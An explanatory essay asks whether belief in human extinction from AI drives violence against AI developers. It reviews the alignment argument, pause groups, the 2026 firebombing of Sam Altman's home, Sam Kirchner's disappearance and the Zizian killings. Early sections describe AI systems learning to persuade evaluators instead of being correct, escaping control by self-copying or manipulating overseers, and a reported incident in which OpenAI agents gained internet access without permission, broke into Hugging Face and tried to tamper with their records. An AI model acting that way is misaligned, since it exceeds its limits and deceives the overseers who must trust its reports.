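# Anti-AI extremism: does belief in human extinction from AI lead to violence against its developers?

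## What does it mean to believe AI could end humanity, and when does opposing AI become extremism?

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Philosophers and theorists had long discussed it, and company executives, campaigners and governments took it up after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In 2025 and 2026, the authorities accused a few people of attacking or threatening AI companies and their leaders. Those accused had held or voiced fears of extinction from AI. The best-known case is the April 2026 firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Judging whether the belief drives people to violence requires knowing what believers claim and what separates an extremist from a person with alarming opinions.

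### The case for extinction risk

The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains that engineers write a fairly small program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the AI until it starts to talk like a person. Nobody chooses the resulting behaviour line by line, so nobody can simply write down what the system should aim for.

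*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes more than one way that training can go wrong. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its behavior conflicts with its developers' intentions, and how to prevent this is the unsolved "alignment problem".

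A misaligned coin-collector harms nobody, but a misaligned system becomes dangerous when it is more capable than the people in charge of it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023) point out that gaining power can be a rational step towards other goals, and that a system might appear to be under control when it is not. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025) list ways experts think a superhuman system could escape human control. It might copy itself onto other hardware, or manipulate the people who could switch it off. It might also have no need to escape, because governments and firms already relied on it for too many decisions to do without it. People could then die as a side effect, for instance because the system took over the electricity grid for its own purposes. Believers do not claim to know the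 details. What Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" also includes some outcomes that leave humans alive but permanently powerless.

Experts disagree about this doctrine, though less than it seems. Amadori and colleagues find that nearly all experts who expect superhuman AI soon also accept that nobody could control such a system if it were misaligned. The optimists among them, including many people at the leading companies, think engineers will solve alignment in time. Other experts expect AI to take over a large share of human work without ever becoming powerful enough to overturn civilisation.

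Speed matters to this argument because slow progress would leave time to notice and correct mistakes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether AI systems could take over AI research and build successively better AI researchers. Progress would speed up if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. If r were below 1, progress would fade because good ideas would become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grew. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But many things could slow it, including shortages of computing power and data, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They place human extinction "at the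 extreme" of what a loss of control could bring.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of escaping control, because agents failed on longer tasks and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. Part of that judgement is now out of date. By September the best systems were finishing AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, and Chan and colleagues had described an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board. The agents gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is good evidence that present systems can get around the limits set for them, but much weaker evidence for the kind of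 system the extinction argument requires, one that holds on to an aim of its own and can defend it against everyone who tries to stop it.

### Who believes it

Prominent people in the AI industry share this fear. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed.

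In September 2026 the subject reached people who had never heard of the statement, after Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, as reported in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Such figures are personal judgements that no one has a way to check. But Hubinger's example shows that a person can think extinction quite likely and still work at an AI company.

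Believers disagree about the remedy. The AI safety community (the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI) has mostly worked with laboratories, research centres and governments. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to pause, as Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

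Pause advocacy means lawful campaigning to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Its best-known organisation is PauseAI, an international federation of volunteer groups. In its charter, PauseAI (2026) calls for a halt to work on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place. It also says, "We are not anti-technology," and its members use AI models to translate the group's website. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch has co-organised a large protest, held two international conferences and secured an open letter signed by 63 politicians.

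Stop AI grew out of a disagreement about tactics. Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate protests, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and both wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. The group they founded blocks the entrances of AI offices and chains doors shut (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). PauseAI wants to wait until developers know how to build advanced AI safely. Stop AI wants a permanent ban because, according to its written proposal, no experiment could ever prove that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and eventually phase out almost all modern neural networks, reasoning that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction". In the same document, the group promises, "We will never turn violent."

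Many people oppose AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the names of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and a parents' group, alongside PauseAI. Residents fight data centres because of the harm to their neighbourhood and the environment. Others object to surveillance, autonomous weapons or the loss of their jobs. Some groups raise both kinds of concern. Morgan found that Stop AI was talking much more about harms other than extinction by early 2026, partly because its organisers had come to think that a message only about doom makes people disengage.

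### Where extremism begins

Violent extremism is the use, planning or encouragement of violence for a political, social or moral cause. A person who urges others to kill for such a cause meets this definition, even if they never touch a weapon. Holding a strange opinion or breaking the law is not enough on its own.

People can hold very radical opinions and remain peaceful. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of Anti-Tech Revolution, a group that wants to dismantle the entire technological system by legal and non-violent means. Holding such a view and trying to persuade others of it is ordinary political activity, even though few people would welcome the result.

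People can believe that AI could kill everyone and still limit their opposition to lawful protest. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* states that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and insists that this is not an exaggeration. It calls for a march in Washington to demand an international treaty.

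The case of Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of Stop AI's organisers, is an example of non-violent lawbreaking. On 22 February 2025 protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused. In 2026 a jury rejected Kaufmyn's defence of necessity, the plea that a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm, and convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the business-interference count on free-speech grounds, according to her lawyer, and that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven.

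District Attorney Brooke Jenkins welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". But the evidence described in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* includes no injury or threat to anyone. Kaufmyn openly broke the law and accepted the penalty. Calling that extremism would put chaining doors in the same category as bombing.

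The obvious example of violent extremism in this field is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who waged a one-man campaign against modern technology from 1978 to 1996. Attacks on property are harder to classify than attacks on people. A sensible reading of the definition includes arson and the sabotage of power supplies, which endanger people even when the attacker hopes they will not, but excludes blocking a doorway or chalking a window.

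### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Anti-technology extremism is violent extremism that aims to destroy or disable modern technology or those who build it. The fullest account of it comes from Mauro Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath. Looking back over resistance to machines since the Industrial Revolution, he finds grievances of three kinds:

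- **Material:** technology threatens people's livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century, belong to a period when new machines put whole trades at risk.
- **Ontological:** technology threatens people's sense of who they are, because it cuts them off from one another and from nature.
- **Existential:** technology threatens the survival of humanity.

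In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) observes that AI touches all three kinds of grievance, which he thinks helps explain why it has become such a prominent target. Extinction risk from AI seems to be the purest existential grievance. Lubrano also places the most violent strand of anti-technology thought in the existential category, which might suggest that people who fear extinction are already halfway to violence.

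The resemblance weakens when we look at what his extremists believe. They are mainly anarchists who favour insurrection, eco-extremists who side with wild nature against humanity, and eco-fascists who think technology corrupts the bond between race and land. All three groups see technology as a single "megamachine", so tightly joined to society that no part of it can be reformed. They have given up on regulation and want the whole system to collapse as soon as possible. They expect an apocalypse, and they act alone or in small cells without leaders.

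A person who fears extinction from AI may well share the sense of approaching catastrophe and the urgency that, on Lubrano's account, help extremists to justify violence. But that fear doesn't include the idea of the megamachine. PauseAI objects to one line of research and would let it resume under safeguards. More than 2,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is public support and a broad scientific consensus that it "can be developed safely and controllably", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*. No safety standard could satisfy someone who wants industrial civilisation gone. Even Stop AI, whose programme comes closest to a general assault on computing, asks governments to act and would accept the collapse of infrastructure to keep people alive, whereas Lubrano's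 extremists have collapse as their aim.

The label "anti-technology extremist" can therefore mislead when someone attacks an AI company. Under the definition above, it covers both an attacker who hopes to prevent extinction and a follower of Kaczynski, because they attack the same target. Their reasons differ, and so does what might dissuade them. The first could in principle give up violence if governments agreed to a pause or researchers showed the technology to be safe. Lubrano treats the attack on Altman's home as one more step in a long, quiet rise of anti-technology violence, which describes the target fairly but leaves the motive open. He also insists that governments should engage with lawful critics, including those who fear extinction, because treating them as a security threat could deepen the grievances that extremists draw on.

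Motives are also usually mixed. Kaufmyn went to jail over a protest by a group founded to prevent human extinction, but when Morgan asked her about the campaign, she blamed corporations for running the world and said that for her it was "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist".

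## What happened in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's offices?

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a young man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in while carrying a jug of kerosene. Moreno-Gama was 20, came from the suburbs of Houston, took classes at a community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria. He has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder.

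Most of the public account of that morning comes from the authorities. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Alexis Villalobos, an FBI agent who investigates domestic terrorism, swore the statement on 13 April to show a judge that there were grounds for an arrest, and included only what was needed for that purpose.

### From Altman's gate to OpenAI's doors

According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama went to two neighbouring houses that Altman owns and threw the device at about 3:37 a.m. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. Nobody reported an injury. By early May officials had not said whether Altman was at home, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

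He arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, at around 5:00 a.m. AP put the gap between the two events at less than an hour, but by the times in the affidavit, it was more than 80 minutes. He allegedly struck the building's glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The evidence for this threat is the guards' recollection, which Villalobos paraphrases without giving the exact words. When San Francisco police arrested him, they found incendiary devices, the kerosene, a lighter and a document.

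Cameras recorded both events, and Villalobos concluded from the footage that the same man appeared in each. In public, his lawyers have argued less about who threw the device than about how serious the act was, so the main dispute is over whether he meant to kill. Deputy Public Defender Diamond Ward called the case "a property crime, at best" and pointed out that the only apparent damage was to a gate, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held as defense*.

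At a bail hearing in May, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan told the judge that the suspect had planned for weeks to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive from Texas and buy kerosene. She said he wanted to kill the people in Altman's house or "flush them out" and kill them as they left. Courthouse News reported her statements in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home will remain*.

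Some evidence weighs against the idea that he meant to ambush people as they fled. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that a housekeeper found a firearm in a San Francisco hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama two days after the attack. Villalobos lists no gun among the things officers took from him at OpenAI. If the gun in the hotel was the one he had brought from Texas, he seems to have left it behind. The cameras at the house also recorded him running away. He could still have hoped that the fire itself would kill someone.

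### The document

The document is the best evidence of an intent to kill. Villalobos describes three parts, all apparently written by Moreno-Gama, whose name appears under the first title. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. If the email came from his account, it will be hard to argue that someone else wrote the document or that he meant to keep it private.

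In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill and commit crimes, he had to "lead by example". He then listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. Federal prosecutors say he also asked others to join his movement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The second part is about humanity's "impending extinction". In the last part, a letter for Altman to read "if you make it", he tells Altman to treat his survival as a divine sign that he should redeem himself.

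The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California presents the first part of the document as an admission that he tried to kill Altman. But the phrase "killed/attempted to kill" and the letter to Altman both allow for his death or survival, so the defendant almost certainly wrote them before he threw anything. That makes the document a statement of what he planned to do, which is more damaging to him than a later confession because nobody can dismiss it as a boast about a fire that only scorched a gate. Ward says the defendant's actions came from "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", AP reported.

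### What he believed, and what he said about violence

In late January 2026, the journalist Andy Mills interviewed Moreno-Gama about his views for a podcast about AI. Mills released an edited version after the arrest as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026).

He told Mills that he had spent much of his childhood arguing in YouTube comment sections, first as a fan of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later as a supporter of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. He was in high school when ChatGPT came out, and at first he loved it because it could do his homework. Then he got curious about how it worked and found videos by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, who are all well known for warning about human extinction from AI. He said he had hoped Yudkowsky was wrong and looked for a solid rebuttal, but never found one.

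He talked about the subject with his parents and other people he knew, and by his own account became annoying about it. His mother suggested that he join an organisation, so he joined PauseAI in 2024. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that, according to PauseAI, he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages on its Discord forum, none of which explicitly called for violence.

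He also published an essay on extinction on Substack, a newsletter platform, a couple of months before the attack, according to Newell Street's *On AI Doom*, a blog post from the month after the attack. The post also mentions another piece of his called "Eulogy for Man".

By January he was also posting on a Discord server for Stop AI, the group that wants a permanent ban. His username there was "Butlerian Jihad", the name of the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Despite the username, he told Mills he had no objection to chatbots or to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He called himself an "AI safetyist" and said he opposed only artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that could match people in every area. He argued that most people would refuse to cross a bridge if an engineer gave it a 25 percent chance of collapsing.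 As remedies, he proposed regulation and a cap or moratorium on new data centres. In Lubrano's terms, he objected to one kind of machine rather than the whole "megamachine", and he gave the same reason as the lawful campaigners.

His most quoted remark is that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. Moreno-Gama wrote this in a message, though some accounts say he said it on the podcast. Mills writes in Longview Investigations, the newsletter of the company behind the podcast, that his team noticed a post in which Moreno-Gama asked the Stop AI server whether he would get banned for talking about violence. A reporter then sent Moreno-Gama a direct message asking him to elaborate, and he replied with the remark. In the interview, recorded later, Mills brought up the phrase himself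 and loosely called it "a post", which probably explains the confusion.

He made the remark in private to a reporter who had asked him about violence, so it is weaker evidence than a public threat or an appeal to other members of the server would have been. When Mills raised it, he said "it shouldn't be taken too literally" and that he would rather be provocative than promote such a thing, but he was being recorded and had good reason to play it down.

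The rest of the interview is less reassuring. He said people should exhaust peaceful means before thinking about violence. Mills asked whether people should stop the extinction of the human race by whatever means necessary if the industry kept going in the same direction. According to Longview Investigations, he paused for a long time, then said "no comment". When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, but his reasons were practical. He said the companies had unlimited resources, one person would not make much of a dent, and it was not worth it. He also said he disagreed with what Mangione had done but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it".

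### The charges

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. Courthouse News reported eight state charges in all, including attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and possession of an incendiary device. The penalties range from 19 years to life in prison. In April, Longview Investigations reported 13 felony counts, more than the eight state and two federal charges court reporters listed in May.

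The two federal charges are attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The law that Villalobos cites counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the second charge appears to concern the Molotov cocktail rather than the gun in the hotel, although Newsmax described it as possession of an unregistered gun.

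Neither federal charge is for terrorism. In the full statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, US attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. Newsmax quoted him as saying "we will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism", without that condition. The published parts of the document are mixed evidence of such a motive. A man who kills an executive to frighten the industry into stopping, or to start a movement, may not be demanding anything of a government.

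### The case in court

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on 14 April. He entered no plea, and the judge ordered him held without bail. He first appeared in federal court on 1 May, and the magistrate judge sent him to the custody of the US Marshals (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home appears in*). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and the judge agreed to Ward's request for a mental health evaluation.

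A week later, Ward asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release Moreno-Gama or set bail at $10,000. She said he had no criminal history and that his mother had moved to support him. Her colleague Nuha Abusamra asked whether prosecutors would have treated the case the same way if the alleged victim had not been a billionaire. Trevisan called that suggestion "offensive and untrue" and said it was luck that nobody had died. Wine kept him in jail, without ruling on his guilt. He said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, citing the violence and the long preparation.

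In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice. Maxwell, citing records obtained by the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that a young woman called the suspect's San Francisco hotel on 8 April, two days after he checked in, to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, and returned to the same hotel on 9 April, the day before the attack. The authorities had not explained the trip, and the police had not identified the caller.

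A request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend or relative could have made the call without knowing Moreno-Gama's plans. Whether he had an accomplice affects how we classify the case. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group, and everything published about him so far fits that description. Having one accomplice would not make him an agent of an organisation, but it would mean that someone else knew what he intended and chose to take part.

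At a hearing on 8 July, the judge set the state preliminary hearing for 19 August, after Moreno-Gama asked for more time. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

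As of July, he was in custody facing both sets of charges and had not been convicted. News searches in December 2026 found no later reports of the case, so it is unclear whether the August hearing took place, what the judge decided, or whether the police ever found the woman.

### The gunshot two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired a shot at Altman's home. Police arrested two suspects and nobody was hurt, according to Global News (2026), which called the shooting a second attack in two days.

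Moreno-Gama could not have been the shooter, because police had arrested him on the Friday. The timing of the two events is weak evidence that they were the start of a campaign, since news of the firebombing had drawn attention to the house and people might shoot at a rich man's home for many reasons. Counting the shooting as violence over AI would require separate evidence of motive, such as a statement by the suspects or messages between them. Without such evidence, it should not be counted among attacks by people who fear extinction.

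### The part his belief played

Both sides in court accept that Moreno-Gama thought AI endangered humanity, but they disagree about whether that belief or an illness moved him to act. Ward told AP that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger. Jenkins said in the spring that there was no evidence of mental health problems. She said he "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News.

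Moreno-Gama held the belief before the attack. He had joined a campaign in 2024 and described the same fear to a journalist in January. Without that history, a manifesto would be weak evidence of motive, because attackers often give a grander reason than their real one. The belief also explains the choice of targets. He allegedly went to the home of the best-known executive in the field and then to that executive's company, carrying a list of others in the industry.

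His fear of extinction does much less to explain why he turned to violence. He had held it for about two years while he debated strangers, pestered his family and posted in forums. In January he still thought that killing Altman would achieve nothing. Judging by the document, by April he had changed his mind about what one attack could do, though not about how strong the companies were. If he could "lead by example" and others followed, it would no longer matter that one person could do so little. He had already noticed how many people were willing to excuse Mangione. This reading fits the published fragments well, but it is inferred from a few phrases.

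In his letter, Moreno-Gama addressed Altman as a sinner who might be offered a second chance. The developers' guilt is not part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, which is about machines whose aims nobody can control and applies even if everyone building them means well. Moreno-Gama may have needed to see Altman as guilty before he could attack him, or the religious language may have come from the crisis his lawyers describe.

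The evidence lacks detail where it would be most useful. Villalobos gives only the title and a one-sentence summary of the part of the document about extinction. The affidavit doesn't cover the weeks between the January interview and the drive to California, when the defendant apparently made up his mind. The defence says his mental health was getting worse over the same period and that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February.

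A trial may not establish a motive either. To convict him of attempted murder, a jury would have to find that he meant to kill, but would not have to decide why.

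## Which other attacks and threats involved fear of extinction, and which had other motives?

Apart from the attack on Altman's home, there is good evidence of a fear of extinction in only one other known case of violence or threatened violence against AI developers. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared after the group told the police that he might be dangerous to people at AI companies. The authorities and the press link six deaths to the Zizians, a small group with roots in circles concerned about AI risk. The alleged motives for those killings have little to do with AI, though commentators often cite the group as another example. In other cases, a man threatened the children of Anthropic's staff over a supposed theft, and someone shot at a politician's house because of data centres.

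### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Kirchner, who was 27 when he vanished, moved from Seattle to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 to found Stop AI. He had studied neuroscience and worked as an electrical technician, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

There is little doubt that he feared extinction from AI. He told an interviewer that extinction was the group's main concern and "the primary emotional thing driving us", as quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. On a podcast in October 2024, he said a criminal record didn't matter if everyone was going to be dead soon. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". The language is extreme, but wanting a prosecution suggests he still expected something from the courts.

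By the autumn of 2025, Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn were awaiting trial on charges of trespassing and other offences at OpenAI's offices, and they had a hearing on Friday 21 November.

Earlier that week, according to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's money, and made statements renouncing non-violence. The person he had assaulted feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, reported that Kirchner wanted the money to buy a weapon, which would have been a practical step towards an attack. In the statement that Techdirt reproduces, Stop AI does not say what he wanted the money for.

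A friend recalled that at their last meeting Kirchner said he was done with non-violence and that it was too late for it, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article. His exact words are uncertain because the account has been summarized and translated, but the remark agrees with what Stop AI said at the time.

The group kept him away from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault. They said he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. They were still in contact on Thursday evening and did not believe he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and empty. He had left his phone and laptop behind.

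Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke to reporters before the hearing that day, but Kirchner did not come to court, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted by Techdirt. OpenAI told its staff in the city to stay inside. A member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity", but the company asked people to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. City Journal, however, said it remained unclear whether Kirchner was the man reported to have made threats near one of the offices.

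On 22 November Stop AI publicly named him and said it had taken steps to warn security staff at the major AI companies. It said it knew of no specific threat, but feared he might be a danger to himself or others. In early December the police were still looking for him and warned that he could be armed. He was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman (2026) profiled the two groups for Fortune in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In July, Omni reported that nobody knew where he was. He is not known to have carried out an attack.

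City Journal's description of Kirchner as "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed" is firmer than the published evidence supports. Nobody has produced a weapon, a plan or a message in which he names a victim. Leaving his phone behind made him harder to trace, which would suit someone preparing an attack, but also someone avoiding a trial or thinking of suicide. Remmelt Ellen, another Stop AI activist, wrote that he hoped Kirchner was alive.

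The warning still deserves weight. It came from people who shared his beliefs and had protested beside him, and publishing it damaged a group that had promised never to turn violent, so they had little reason to invent it. There is strong evidence that Kirchner feared extinction, fairly good evidence that he had stopped believing in non-violence, and weak evidence that he was preparing to kill anyone. The only reported violence was against a fellow campaigner, in a quarrel over money.

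### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose group around Jack LaSota, who goes by Ziz. The group's members do not use the name and deny having a leader. Most are young, and several have worked in computing. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press story from February 2026, describes their shared beliefs as radical views on veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence.

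LaSota had a connection with AI risk through the rationalists, a community devoted to clearer thinking in which many people worry about advanced AI. She came to the San Francisco Bay Area to join them, and went to events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, until its staff stopped inviting her. She and her friends came to despise that organisation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was by then studying how to make AI safe. They accused both of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019 LaSota and three others protested at a retreat in California, some of them in robes and masks, and the police arrested all four.

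The deaths began three years later, and they fall into four separate incidents.

**The landlord, November 2022.** Some members of the group lived in vehicles on land that Curtis Lind owned in Vallejo, California. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued. By his account, several people attacked him after calling him over to fix a water leak. They stabbed him dozens of times and blinded him in one eye. Lind, who was 80, shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian, who had taken part in the 2019 protest. Prosecutors charged Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham with her murder, because California law can hold people responsible for a death that their crime provokes. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

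In December 2022, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle had become close to LaSota that year. In June 2026 the district attorney charged Michelle with murder and accused her of killing her parents on her 30th birthday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the new evidence included ballistics and a large store of messages and other data from her phone. According to Law & Crime, the killings came after Rita tried to "bury the hatchet" with Michelle, who allegedly later wrote a list of mistakes made during the killings. The Baltimore Banner reported that the prosecutor said Michelle did not act alone. Michelle denies any part in the deaths. In a court filing before the charges, she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself.

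Lind survived the first attack and was going to testify about it. On 17 January 2025, before he could, someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that the motive was to silence Lind.

**The border agent, 20 January 2025.** Three days later, a Border Patrol agent stopped a car on a motorway in Vermont. Inside were Teresa Youngblut, 21, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German citizen whose immigration status the authorities were questioning. Days earlier, a hotel worker had reported that the pair wore tactical gear and seemed to be armed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont*, Youngblut got out and opened fire without warning. The agent, David Maland, died. Bauckholt also died, after another agent returned fire. WBUR's *Zizians group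 member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) reports that Youngblut pleaded not guilty in September 2025, in her first court appearance after prosecutors announced that they would seek the death penalty. The authorities accuse Michelle Zajko of supplying the guns. Zajko says the authorities have framed Youngblut and are hiding evidence that would clear her.

In early February 2026, seven members of the group were in jail in three states. One of them, Daniel Blank, was released on bail later that month, according to Associated Press' *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out* (2026). LaSota faces drug and gun charges, including one of being an armed fugitive, but is not charged with any killing. By October 2026, no court had convicted anyone over the deaths.

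### Were the Zizian killings about AI?

Prosecutors allege that members of the group killed four people. Techdirt called the group a "murder cult" of people who believe in AI doom, and WBUR wrote that people have linked it to six "killings in three states". Those six include the deaths of two members, Borhanian and Bauckholt. Lind shot Borhanian while defending himself, and a federal agent apparently shot Bauckholt.

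Those four people were a landlord, a married couple and a border agent, and none of them built AI or had any known connection with the industry. The alleged motives are a dispute over rent, a family rift and the silencing of a witness. The Justice Department gave no motive in the Vermont case, where the encounter began when Youngblut and Bauckholt were pulled over in a traffic stop. OpenAI was about an hour's drive from Lind's property, so the group could have targeted it if they had wanted to stop the development of AI.

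Although City Journal is hostile to anti-AI activism, it similarly concluded that the killings "were not political assassinations" and attributed them to petty grievances or psychosis. Prosecutors later charged Michelle Zajko, and the family quarrel they describe fits the petty grievance explanation.

A better argument for an AI connection is that ideas from the same circles made the group more willing to fight. Its members had an unusual reading of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how a rational agent should choose. Roughly, the agent should pick the policy it would want every copy of its reasoning to follow. An agent known never to give in to threats has less reason to fear them, because nobody gains by making them. The Zizians apparently took this to mean that they should resist any perceived wrong, whatever the consequences, which could lead them to violence even in a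 rent dispute.

This may well be part of the explanation, but it concerns how to behave in a conflict. A person could adopt it without having any opinion about AI, and most people who fear extinction have never heard of it. To the extent that it explains the killings, the cause was one group's strange philosophy, not fear of extinction.

From jail, Snyder dictated to reporters a long letter addressed to Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning that AI will cause human extinction. In it he said he had once been a follower of Yudkowsky but no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that an audience "should not be a reward for crime". The letter is good evidence that Snyder cared what Yudkowsky thought of him, but it does little to show that he killed Lind, a landlord, over AI. Prosecutors have a simpler explanation for why Lind was killed that week.

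Trials could still change this account. The messages on Zajko's phone may show what the members discussed before each death, and a court might hear that some of them saw their victims as obstacles to a larger mission. Nothing published so far suggests that they did. The only AI-related institutions the group is known to have confronted were trying to make AI safe.

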